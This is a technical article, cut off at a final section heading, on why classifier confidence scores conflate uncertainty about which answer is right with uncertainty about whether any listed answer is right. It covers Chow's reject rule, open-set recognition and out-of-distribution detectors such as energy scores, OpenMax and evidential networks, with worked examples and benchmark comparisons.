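# Uncertainty about which answer is right and uncertainty about whether any answer exists

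## Two kinds of uncertainty and how systems decline to answer

Many machine-learning systems choose one answer from a set of candidates. An image classifier chooses among the classes in its training data, and a language model may choose among options in a quiz, phrases in a passage or its own drafts. Such a system can be uncertain about which candidate is right, or about whether any of them is. The usual confidence scores are poor measures of the second kind of uncertainty.

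Suppose the candidates are A, B and C. If one of them is right, it is A with probability 0.90, B with 0.07 and C with 0.03. But the probability that any of them is right is only 0.40. The overall probability of A is therefore 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, that of B is 0.028 and that of C is 0.012. The remaining 0.60 is the probability that all three are wrong. Someone who sees only "A, 90%" will expect A to be right nine times in ten, but it will be right a little more than one time in three.

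The general identity is:

P(k is right) = P(some candidate is right) × P(k is right, given that some candidate is)

The probability that candidate k is right equals P(some candidate is right) × P(k is right | some candidate is right). This follows from the definition of conditional probability, since k cannot be right unless some candidate is. When at most one candidate can be right, the conditional probabilities add up to 1, so the products add up to P(some candidate is right).

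Different situations can give the same product. If the list almost certainly contains the answer (0.90) but A's share is only 0.40, A's probability is again 0.36. More evidence about A, B and C would help in this case, but it would be nearly useless in the original example, where the most likely problem is that the list omits the answer.

### From logits to probabilities

A neural network classifier does not normally compute the two factors separately. It gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

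p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 3.4, 0.85 and 0 into probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces to the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the K classes. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) reinterprets the softmax output as the probability of a class given that the input is "domestic", meaning from one of the known classes.

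This reading explains how a classifier can be overconfident about inputs unlike its training data. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image from outside the training distribution. The probability that the image is of a familiar kind might be only 0.1, and the probability that it is both of a familiar kind and in the top class might be 0.09. The classifier reports the second probability divided by the first, which is 0.9.

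In theory, the fix is simple. *Free Lunch for Generating Effective Outlier Supervision* (2023) derives a softmax with an extra term in the denominator for "none of the known classes", and shows that the resulting probability splits into exactly the two factors of the identity. In the example above, the three exponentials sum to about 33, and an extra term of 50 would lower A from 0.90 to 0.36. In practice, it is hard to determine the extra term because ordinary training data contain no cases without a right class. Without them, Hsu and colleagues write, "there is no principled way to learn" the separate quantities. Their own method builds the quotient into the network's structure and relies on training to push its parts toward the right roles. Training encourages this but does not guarantee it.

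### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers judge confidence scores mainly by calibration and ranking. A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence should be right. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

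Two confidence scores can have nearly the same AUROC but very different calibration errors. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked the small language model Phi-3 whether it could answer trivia questions, and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The score from the last layer at the last token had an AUROC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 5.4 percentage points. A plain average over layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.641 but a calibration error of 17.0 points.

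Both measures also depend on the test cases. If a classifier is calibrated on images that all belong to its classes, its scores give the probability that an answer is right only when the image belongs to one of those classes. If only 40% of the images its users send belong to those classes, and its scores do not change, its answers at 0.90 will be right 36% of the time. AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the highest softmax probability as a confidence score and tested it on two tasks: telling wrong answers from right ones, and telling out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a different source than the training data) from familiar ones. A score that works well for the first task may not work well for the second.

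### Chow's rule

Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold and declining otherwise. Its theory goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation who worked on machines for reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, both reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), consider a machine that may identify a character or reject it "if the data are ambiguous". A rejected character is rescanned or goes to a human inspector.

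Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining, and let p be the probability that the top candidate is right.

Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and declining has a loss of c, so declining has the lower expected loss when p < 1 − c.

If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not matter once it is over the threshold. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same decision. A system can therefore learn when to decline without learning to estimate probabilities well.

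Chow's model assumes that every mark the machine reads is one of the listed characters, because their prior probabilities add up to 1. The highest probability among n candidates can therefore never fall below 1/n, so the rule never declines once the penalty for declining, c, exceeds 1 − 1/n. With three candidates and a penalty of 0.7, the system always answers, even if all three candidates are almost certainly wrong.

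In the opening example, with c at 0.2, the score of 0.90 clears the threshold, so the system answers. The score implies an expected loss of 0.10, but the true expected loss is 0.64, more than three times the loss from declining. The error is in the score rather than the threshold, since the same rule declines when given the true probability of a correct answer, 0.36.

Chow's 1970 paper relies on the same assumption when it shows that an engineer can work out a machine's error rate from its rejections, without checking any answers. If the machine must always answer, its error rate is the average of 1 − p, and the engineer can calculate that average from the curve of rejections against thresholds. This saves money when labels are expensive. But if the list is incomplete, the estimate is too low, and the rejection curve doesn't show the error. The opening example adds 0.10 to the estimated errors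 and 0.64 to the actual ones.

Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, encountered the problem in software for reading historic prints. When a symbol is broken, the classifier receives fragments that may not be characters at all, yet the class probabilities for each fragment still add up to 1. Dalitz also rejects adding an "unknown" class, because training data from the known classes do not show how unknown inputs are distributed. That objection is weaker when developers can collect realistic examples of inputs with no right class, though they can never collect all of them.

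### Three research traditions

Dalitz credits Dubuisson and Masson with separating two reasons to reject in 1993. They called Chow's kind an ambiguity reject and added a distance reject for patterns so far from all the training examples that they probably belong to no training class. These are now called ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces ambiguity to classes that overlap or to a model too simple for the true boundary between them. Novelty can come from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, deliberate attacks or changes in the world since training. Some methods apply both kinds of rejection at once, including the prediction sets in *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025).

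Novelty is only a proxy for having no correct label to choose. Hsu and colleagues separate semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class missing from the training set, from non-semantic shift, where a familiar class appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a dog in a cartoon. Both look novel, but the cartoon dog still has a correct label. Conversely, a wolf shown to a classifier of dog breeds may look so much like a husky that it doesn't seem novel, even though every label is wrong.

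Open-set recognition assumes that the list of known classes is incomplete. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalized the problem for image recognition in 2013. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the closed-set assumption, under which a classifier for cats and dogs implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. An open-set system must classify the known classes correctly and also flag inputs that belong to none of them. This is considerably harder, partly because the set of unknown classes is unbounded.

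Research on unanswerable questions developed separately, among people who build systems that read text. It took its present form in 2018, when Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang extended SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying passages do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to resemble answerable ones. A detector of unusual inputs is of little help with them, because the question and the passage may each look ordinary even though the passage does not answer the question.

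### Four ways for an answer to be missing

A quiz asking who designed a town's bridge may list three engineers when the designer was a fourth. When the correct answer is missing, models often still choose one of the options with high confidence, as *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found for questions about videos and *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found for text. A longer list would help, and so might a null option such as "none of the above".

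The answer may instead be missing from the supplied text but available elsewhere, as when a passage describes the bridge without naming the designer and another document gives the name. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) studied questions that depend on a definition the text lacks. The researchers tested three possible warning signs of wrong answers from the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash: disagreement across ten samples, the spread of votes over the options, and the model's stated confidence. Each separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.62, not far above guessing. For common words that the task had redefined, the AUROC for stated confidence fell to 0.463, slightly worse than guessing. Stated confidence did flag errors well once the text included the definition. This is the pattern we would expect if stated confidence reflects uncertainty about which candidate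 is right, but not whether the text lacks the information needed to answer.

If the town has no bridge, the question of who designed it has no answer. No document or better model will supply a name, and the correct response is to deny the premise. A mathematical problem with contradictory conditions is the same kind of case.

Lastly, the designer's name may be in a county archive that was not part of a language model's training data. A right answer exists, but the model can't produce it. Chen and colleagues' working definition is that a question lies within a model's knowledge boundary if the model answers it correctly when it picks the most probable token at every step. This test is convenient but slightly harsh, since other ways of generating text sometimes produce a right answer that this one misses. They also distinguish answer-level uncertainty, which concerns a particular answer after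 the model has generated it, from query-level uncertainty, which concerns the question before the model generates any answer. If the query-level score is poor, a developer can have the system search for documents, reason for longer or pass the question to a larger model.

The cases overlap because a question with no answer in the world also has none in the list, the text or the model. All four cases lower P(some candidate is right), so even a perfect estimate of that probability would not determine which remedy to try.

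### Why this is not the aleatoric–epistemic distinction

Machine learning's standard division of uncertainty, into aleatoric and epistemic, differs from the division between uncertainty about which answer is right and uncertainty about whether any answer exists. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of labels for each input. It comes from noisy labels or overlapping classes. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that distribution, and it should shrink with more training data. The boundary depends on the analysis. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which makes the uncertainty epistemic.

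Uncertainty about which candidate is right can be of either type, and so can uncertainty about whether any is:

| | Aleatoric: more data of the same kind would not settle it | Epistemic: more data would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate is right | A smudged digit that is a 1 as often as a 7 | A bulldog, for a dog–wolf classifier with no bulldogs in its training set |
| Whether any candidate is right | A faint stroke that is a stray pen mark as often as a broken 1 | A fox, for the same dog–wolf classifier |

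The bulldog example comes from *Rethinking Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Active Open-Set Annotation* (2025). The bulldog causes high epistemic uncertainty because it looks unlike the dogs in the training set, but "dog" is one of the available labels and is correct. The faint stroke is the opposite case. An engineer with a million correctly labeled strokes like it would know precisely that half of them are not characters, but still couldn't tell whether the next one is.

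Part of the confusion comes from how the standard division treats the list. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the usual methods assume the model is well specified, and that the related closed-world assumption often fails in practice. One attempt to account for this within the standard division, *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (2023), splits epistemic uncertainty into confusion among the known classes and ignorance. This comes close to the split in the identity but leaves out the faint stroke.

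The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are less settled than their wide use suggests. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two, each of which is certain of a different answer. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to zero if it depends on how many survive. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used the distinction to cover more concepts than two categories can hold. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, among scores from one common mathematical decomposition, the aleatoric ones detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the epistemic ones. If unfamiliar inputs were simply a matter of epistemic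 uncertainty, the epistemic scores should have done better.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, prefers a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether an analysis uses adequate variables and categories. On this view, what the analyst left out does not widen the error bars, because it does not enter the calculation. Fauriat concludes that no formal method can deal with this uncertainty from inside the chosen frame. That seems right for a fixed softmax classifier, but less clearly right for the systems people can build around one. A developer who has collected cases with no right candidate can estimate P(some candidate is right) and check the estimate against new cases. Fauriat would answer that the collection is itself a frame, and the estimate is indeed only as good as the resemblance between the collected cases and the cases with no right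 candidate that occur in use.

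## Image classifiers shown an object of no known class

Suppose a classifier's only classes are cats, dogs and horses, and someone shows it a teapot. The network still produces three logits, and softmax still turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers have tried to detect that the teapot belongs to none of the classes by using what the network computes before softmax, or by giving the network a different kind of output. These methods partly work, but less reliably than one would first expect from the mathematics.

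### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / (exp(z_1 + c) + … + exp(z_K + c))

= exp(c) × exp(z_k) / (exp(c) × (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)))

= p_k

Suppose one image gets logits of 8, 6 and 2, and another gets −1, −3 and −7. Each logit is 9 lower for the second image, so softmax gives about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 for both. Adding a null option whose logit is always 0 distinguishes the two images. Its exponential is always 1, while the exponentials of the three class logits sum to about 3,392 for the first image and 0.42 for the second. The null option therefore gets a probability of 1/3,393, or about 0.0003, for the first image and 1/1.42, or about 0.70, for the second.

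The null option's share rises to 0.70 only because its logit is fixed at 0. If that logit also fell by 9, the share would stay at 0.0003. And 0.70 is a sound estimate of the probability that no class is right only if the model was trained to treat 0 as the logit for that outcome.

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses a separate familiarity score to decide whether an image belongs to any known class. One of the scores it lists, the maximum softmax probability, is itself conditional on the image belonging to a known class. That score can still work if unfamiliar images produce flatter probabilities, but its definition does not guarantee that they will.

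### Energy and the largest logit

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two real images. One came from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and the other came from a collection of house numbers. A classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes gave the CIFAR-10 image a top softmax probability of 1.0 and the house number 0.99. The two images' energies differed much more, at −11.19 and −7.11.

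Energy is a single number computed from all the logits:

E = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Larger logits give lower energy, so a detector flags images whose energy is above a threshold. The full definition includes a temperature that rescales the logits, but Liu and colleagues found that leaving it at 1 worked well. In the worked example, the energies are −8.13 and 0.87, which differ by exactly 9, the constant that softmax discarded.

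The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is the largest logit plus the energy:

log p_max = z_max − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) = z_max + E

The largest logit plus the energy is 8 − 8.13 = −0.13 for the first image and −1 + 0.87 = −0.13 for the second. Both equal the logarithm of 0.88, the largest softmax probability. Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, and that these tendencies partly cancel in the sum.

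A threshold on energy is equivalent to a threshold on the share of a null option with a logit of 0. The exponentials of the class logits sum to exp(−E), so the null option's share is 1/(1 + exp(−E)), which rises with energy and depends on nothing else.

The largest logit is an even simpler score, at 8 for the first image and −1 for the second. It never differs from −E by more than log K, which is about 2.3 for ten classes, so the two scores often rank images similarly. Both are easy to compute for any model with a softmax output, including a language model.

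Researchers usually compare such detectors by FPR95, the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar images pass. Lower is better. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six sets of unfamiliar images, Liu and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% with maximum softmax to 33.0% with energy. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it fell only from 80.4% to 73.6%. AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose by one point on average, to 91.9%, but fell for images of textures and house numbers. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to the threshold at which 95% of familiar images pass.

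### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) argued that a threshold on softmax probabilities rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Their method, OpenMax, compares all of an image's logits with those typical of the predicted class.

A developer first runs the training images through the network and keeps the ones it classifies correctly. For each class, the developer averages the logit vectors of these images and measures how far each image lies from the average. The developer then fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values, to the largest distances. The fitted curve converts a new image's distance from the average into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.

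OpenMax gives each of an image's highest-scoring classes a weight between 0 and 1, with a low weight if the image is probably an outlier for that class. It multiplies each class's logit by its weight and transfers the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 turn logits of 8, 6 and 2 into 4, 3 and 2. The 7 units removed become the logit of the unknown class, and softmax over all four logits gives that class a probability of 0.93. As *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes the final rule, the system rejects the image if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold. OpenMax is an early way to combine novelty with ordinary uncertainty about the class.

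OpenMax relies on the tendency of related classes to get high logits together. An image of a real hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and large fish, but not for baseballs. A "fooling" image, which looks meaningless to people but which someone has optimized to score highly as a hammerhead, may raise that one logit without the rest of the pattern. For the same reason, Bendale and Boult acknowledge, a type of shark missing from the training set may produce a pattern too close to a known shark's for OpenMax to reject it.

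The transfer also makes sense only for positive logits. Halving a logit of −1 gives −0.5, which raises the class's score instead of lowering it. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) calls the result a "pseudo-probability", an apt term because the calculation does not include how often unknown objects appear. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out that OpenMax leaves the network's features unchanged. It therefore cannot separate two objects that the network represents in the same way.

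### One-versus-rest outputs

Another approach replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Each logit goes through the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A class's sigmoid output is the share it would get in a softmax against a single null option with a logit of 0. The outputs need not add up to 1, so they can all be low. Logits of −1, −3 and −7 give 0.27, 0.05 and 0.001, which amounts to a "no" for each class. Logits of 8, 6 and 2 give 0.9997, 0.998 and 0.88.

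These numbers are meaningful only if the developer also trains the network with separate outputs. For an image of class y, the training loss is then

−log σ(z_y) − (the sum of log(1 − σ(z_j)) over all the other classes j)

The loss is low when the correct class's logit is well above 0 and the others are well below 0. Adding 9 to every logit would push the logits of wrong classes above 0, and the loss would rise. Training therefore fixes the overall level of the logits, at least for familiar images.

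Training a separate sigmoid output for each class does not determine how high the outputs will be for an unfamiliar object such as a teapot. Every training image belongs to a known class, so there is never an example for which all the answers should be "no". With only cats and dogs, "Is it a dog?" has the opposite answer to "Is it a cat?" for every training image, so the network can learn one logit z for cats and use −z for dogs. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the outputs then add up to 1 for every image, including teapots, and cannot both be low, just as with softmax. With more classes, the network may be more likely to learn what each one looks like, but the loss still does not require low outputs for unfamiliar objects.

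### Evidence, vacuity and dissonance

Evidential networks estimate how much evidence there is for each class as well as how it is divided. In the version described by Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, the network gives each class k an amount of evidence e_k that cannot be negative. Adding 1 to each amount gives the strengths α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the strengths, then:

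expected probability of class k = α_k / S

belief in class k: b_k = e_k / S

vacuity = K / S

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. Vacuity measures lack of evidence. Dissonance measures conflict, and is high when different classes have similar amounts of belief:

dissonance = the sum over classes i of b_i × (the average balance between i and the other classes, weighted by their beliefs)

The balance between classes i and j is 1 − |b_i − b_j| / (b_i + b_j), or 0 if either belief is 0. With three classes, the measures behave as follows:

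| Strengths | Expected probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1, 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

Strengths of 50, 50 and 50 mean 49 units of evidence for each class, while strengths of 1, 1 and 1 mean no evidence for any. Both sets give the same expected probabilities, so no score computed from those probabilities can distinguish them. Hu and Khan (2021) give the example of a restaurant review classifier in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*. A review that calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price should have strengths of 50 and 50, while the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry" should have strengths of 1 and 1.

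Whether a network produces such numbers depends on its training. The basic loss is the expected squared error, which for each class equals

(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

where y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and p_k is the expected probability. The second term shrinks as S grows, so training rewards more evidence on familiar images. But nothing in the loss rewards less evidence on unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate artificial outliers and added a reward for high vacuity on them. They report a 7% improvement over the best alternative when CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 was not. Hu and Khan used real text from other sources, along with artificially altered examples, and found that sentences made of random words did not help. The vacuity score thus needs a good supply of unfamiliar examples, which the formulas themselves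 do not provide.

### Benchmark results

Later tests have not consistently found energy better than maximum softmax. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a different network on CIFAR-10 and found maximum softmax better. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, found energy slightly better on CIFAR-100 and clearly better on ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent.

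| Study and familiar images | Maximum softmax | Largest logit | Energy | Study's other new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | not reported | 33.0 | none |
| Liang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 37.2 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 34.9 |
| Liang and colleagues, ImageNet with CLIP | 78.8 | 77.5 | 81.6 | 75.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 33.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, ImageNet | 44.6 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 16.0 |

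The rows use different networks and different unfamiliar images, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Even within a row, which method ranks higher can depend on the measure. In the last row, energy has a better FPR95 than maximum softmax but a worse AUROC (85.5% against 86.9%).

Many newer detectors use features, the numbers a network computes in the layers before the logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from each class's average, relative to how much they normally vary. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 39.2% on ImageNet for its new score, compared with 57.9% for maximum softmax. On the hardest of its five test sets, the detector still accepted 70.0% of unfamiliar images.

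The most difficult recent benchmark comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 655 ImageNet validation images that are mislabelled and fit none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight supervised classifiers. The best combination, which used a variant of Mahalanobis distance, failed to flag 64.4% of the images, and the best result for the older ResNet50 network was 80.2%. The study also covered models like CLIP, but no combination missed fewer than 51%.

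These images are unusually hard because people had already accepted each one as an example of the wrong class. More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as a different breed. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to how often a classifier accepts objects that closely resemble a known class, but a poor guide for objects that clearly don't. The annotators started with 2,597 doubtful images and could not settle on a label for 980, even with AI descriptions and reverse image search.

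With models like CLIP, the null option can be made of names for other things. NegLabel, one method that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, adds many names from outside the known classes and calculates what share of an image's total similarity belongs to the known names. Like a fixed logit of 0, the added names appear only in the denominator, but their scores depend on the image, so a photograph of a teapot can match the word "teapot". The method depends on having suitable names, and its standard procedure picks those least similar to the known classes. It therefore seems better suited to detecting a teapot than an unknown fish that resembles a known one.

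### Why large logits need not mean familiarity

These results are mixed partly because ordinary training does not depend on the constant that energy is supposed to recover. Classifiers normally learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the right class. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither p_y nor the loss, even if the constant differs from image to image, so nothing in the loss makes large logits a sign that an image is familiar. For example, a developer could add 9 to every logit whenever the image shows a teapot. The loss and the predictions would stay the same, but teapots would then have very low energy.

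Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of familiar images, because it raises the logit of the right class, which dominates the sum. This is a reasonable description of what training tends to do. If a training step acted directly on the logits, it would raise the right class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lower each of the others in proportion to its class's probability. A small step of this kind lowers the energy whenever the right class already has more than half the probability.

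However, the increase and the decreases add up to zero, so the average logit does not change. Under ordinary gradient descent, the updates to the final-layer weights that connect a feature to the K classes also sum to zero. The total of those weights therefore stays at its small random starting value, or moves closer to zero if the weights are shrunk during training, as is common. In a network trained this way, the average logit should be nearly the same for every image, familiar or not.

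The worked example is therefore a little misleading about real classifiers. Its two sets of logits average 5.3 and −3.7, and an ordinary classifier should rarely produce such a pair. In practice, energy and the largest logit probably detect the spread of the logits rather than a constant added to all of them.

The results of Liang and colleagues support this explanation. They observe that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the largest logit and the others, although by default they keep only the top fifth of the classes. For logits of 8, 6 and 2, the differences are 2 and 6, so the average is 4. Subtracting 9 from each logit gives −1, −3 and −7, and the average is still 4. Like softmax, LogitGap doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit, yet it had a lower FPR95 than energy in both of their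 tests in the table. It could be calculated from the full list of softmax probabilities, since z_1 − z_j = log(p_1 / p_j). Softmax therefore preserves much of the useful information, which a detector loses if it uses only the highest probability.

The familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer (2022), which *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) summarizes, may explain why unfamiliar images have a smaller spread. According to the hypothesis, detectors succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so an image that activates few of them will tend to have logits close to zero. In the 2024 paper's experiments, unfamiliar images were harder to detect after resizing, which preserves their overall structure, than after cropping, which disrupts it.

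If the hypothesis is right, detectors will consistently miss objects whose novelty lies in features that the network does not capture, as *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns. For example, a classifier of horses and cars may not need to capture stripes. A zebra would then have all the familiar features of a horse, and the logits would not show the difference.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

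Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that such failures are unavoidable for a classifier trained only on known classes. Logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign, and feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the known classes.

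Their experiments show that label uncertainty can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right. Networks gave uncertain predictions for these images even though the images were familiar, and logit-based scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it classified real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly confident about close-up images of striped patterns, and none of the logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 for maximum softmax was 66.5%.

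Methods that rely on a network's features can also fail. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had not required it to tell the two apart. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

To measure how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle made errors on the harder sets, and they call these errors irreducible. They found that ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular detection task. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis distance method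 by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images will appear.

They then consider several standard remedies:

- **Training for uncertainty on outliers.** This improved detection on most sets of new classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes, which the network should still classify.
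- **An extra "unseen" class.** A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
- **Larger models.** These did better, but more than 5% error remained for the oracle even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data.
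- **Modeling the familiar images directly.** A model of how probable an image is among familiar images does not show how probable it is among unfamiliar ones, and the best detector needs the ratio of the two.

Suppose, for example, that familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centered on 2. A value of −3 is very rare among familiar values, so a density model would flag it as unfamiliar. But it is even rarer among unfamiliar values, so it is almost certainly familiar. Knowing this requires some assumption about the unfamiliar values.

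Li and colleagues make a similar case against epistemic uncertainty. They argue that unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about a model's parameters, and with it the epistemic uncertainty. Unfamiliar objects would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity cannot be the same thing. In their experiment with three classes, detection of unfamiliar objects did get worse as the training set grew. The general argument is less secure, because it assumes that familiar data eventually determine a single set of parameters. In a large network, many different settings might give the same answers for every familiar image but different answers for an unfamiliar object such as a teapot.

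### How far the criticism goes

The best reply is that these scores, though only proxies for familiarity, can still be useful if they usually differ between familiar objects and the unfamiliar ones that actually appear. Li and colleagues themselves find that more accurate classifiers are generally better at detection, and that pretraining on many classes helps. Their argument rules out a guarantee for every possible object, but not good performance in a particular setting.

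The oracle is linear and uses the features of only one layer, so a more flexible detector, or one that uses several layers, could also reduce the "irreducible" error. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) locates some of the lost information in the network's final step. Training gives very small weights to some features that do not help to distinguish the known classes, but those features may still help to distinguish known from unknown. The method uses the features both before and after weighting, and experiments show that both contribute to its improved performance. This would help with the zebra only if the network had learned to represent stripes.

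Some apparent failures come from flawed benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the classifier's training classes as unfamiliar. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' finding about missing features, which, unlike a flawed benchmark, cannot be repaired.

An input can come from another source and still have a right answer. In one of their tests on text, Li and colleagues used a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions, which they count as a failure of detection. But one of the three labels was right for each caption pair, so accepting them was not necessarily a mistake for someone who wants to know whether any label is right.

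The strongest recent results come from giving the detector access to unfamiliar images. DART, a method from Lee and colleagues, works on a stream of unlabeled images that mixes familiar and unfamiliar ones. It first uses maximum softmax to divide the images roughly into two groups, then averages each group's features in several layers. It scores every image by its relative distance to the two averages, which it updates as more images arrive. On ImageNet, its average FPR95 was 16.0%, compared with 44.6% for maximum softmax.

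This success is consistent with the criticism, because DART learns which features matter from the unfamiliar images themselves. It also depends on those images having something in common. In the main tests, the unfamiliar images made up half of each batch and came from a single dataset. When Lee and colleagues mixed unfamiliar images from five datasets, using a different network, the AUROC was only 68.1%. They consider such a mixture unlikely in practice, since a self-driving car may encounter a new type of vehicle but not medical scans. That is plausible for a car's camera, but less so for a website where anyone can upload any image.

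## One classifier with two reasons to reject

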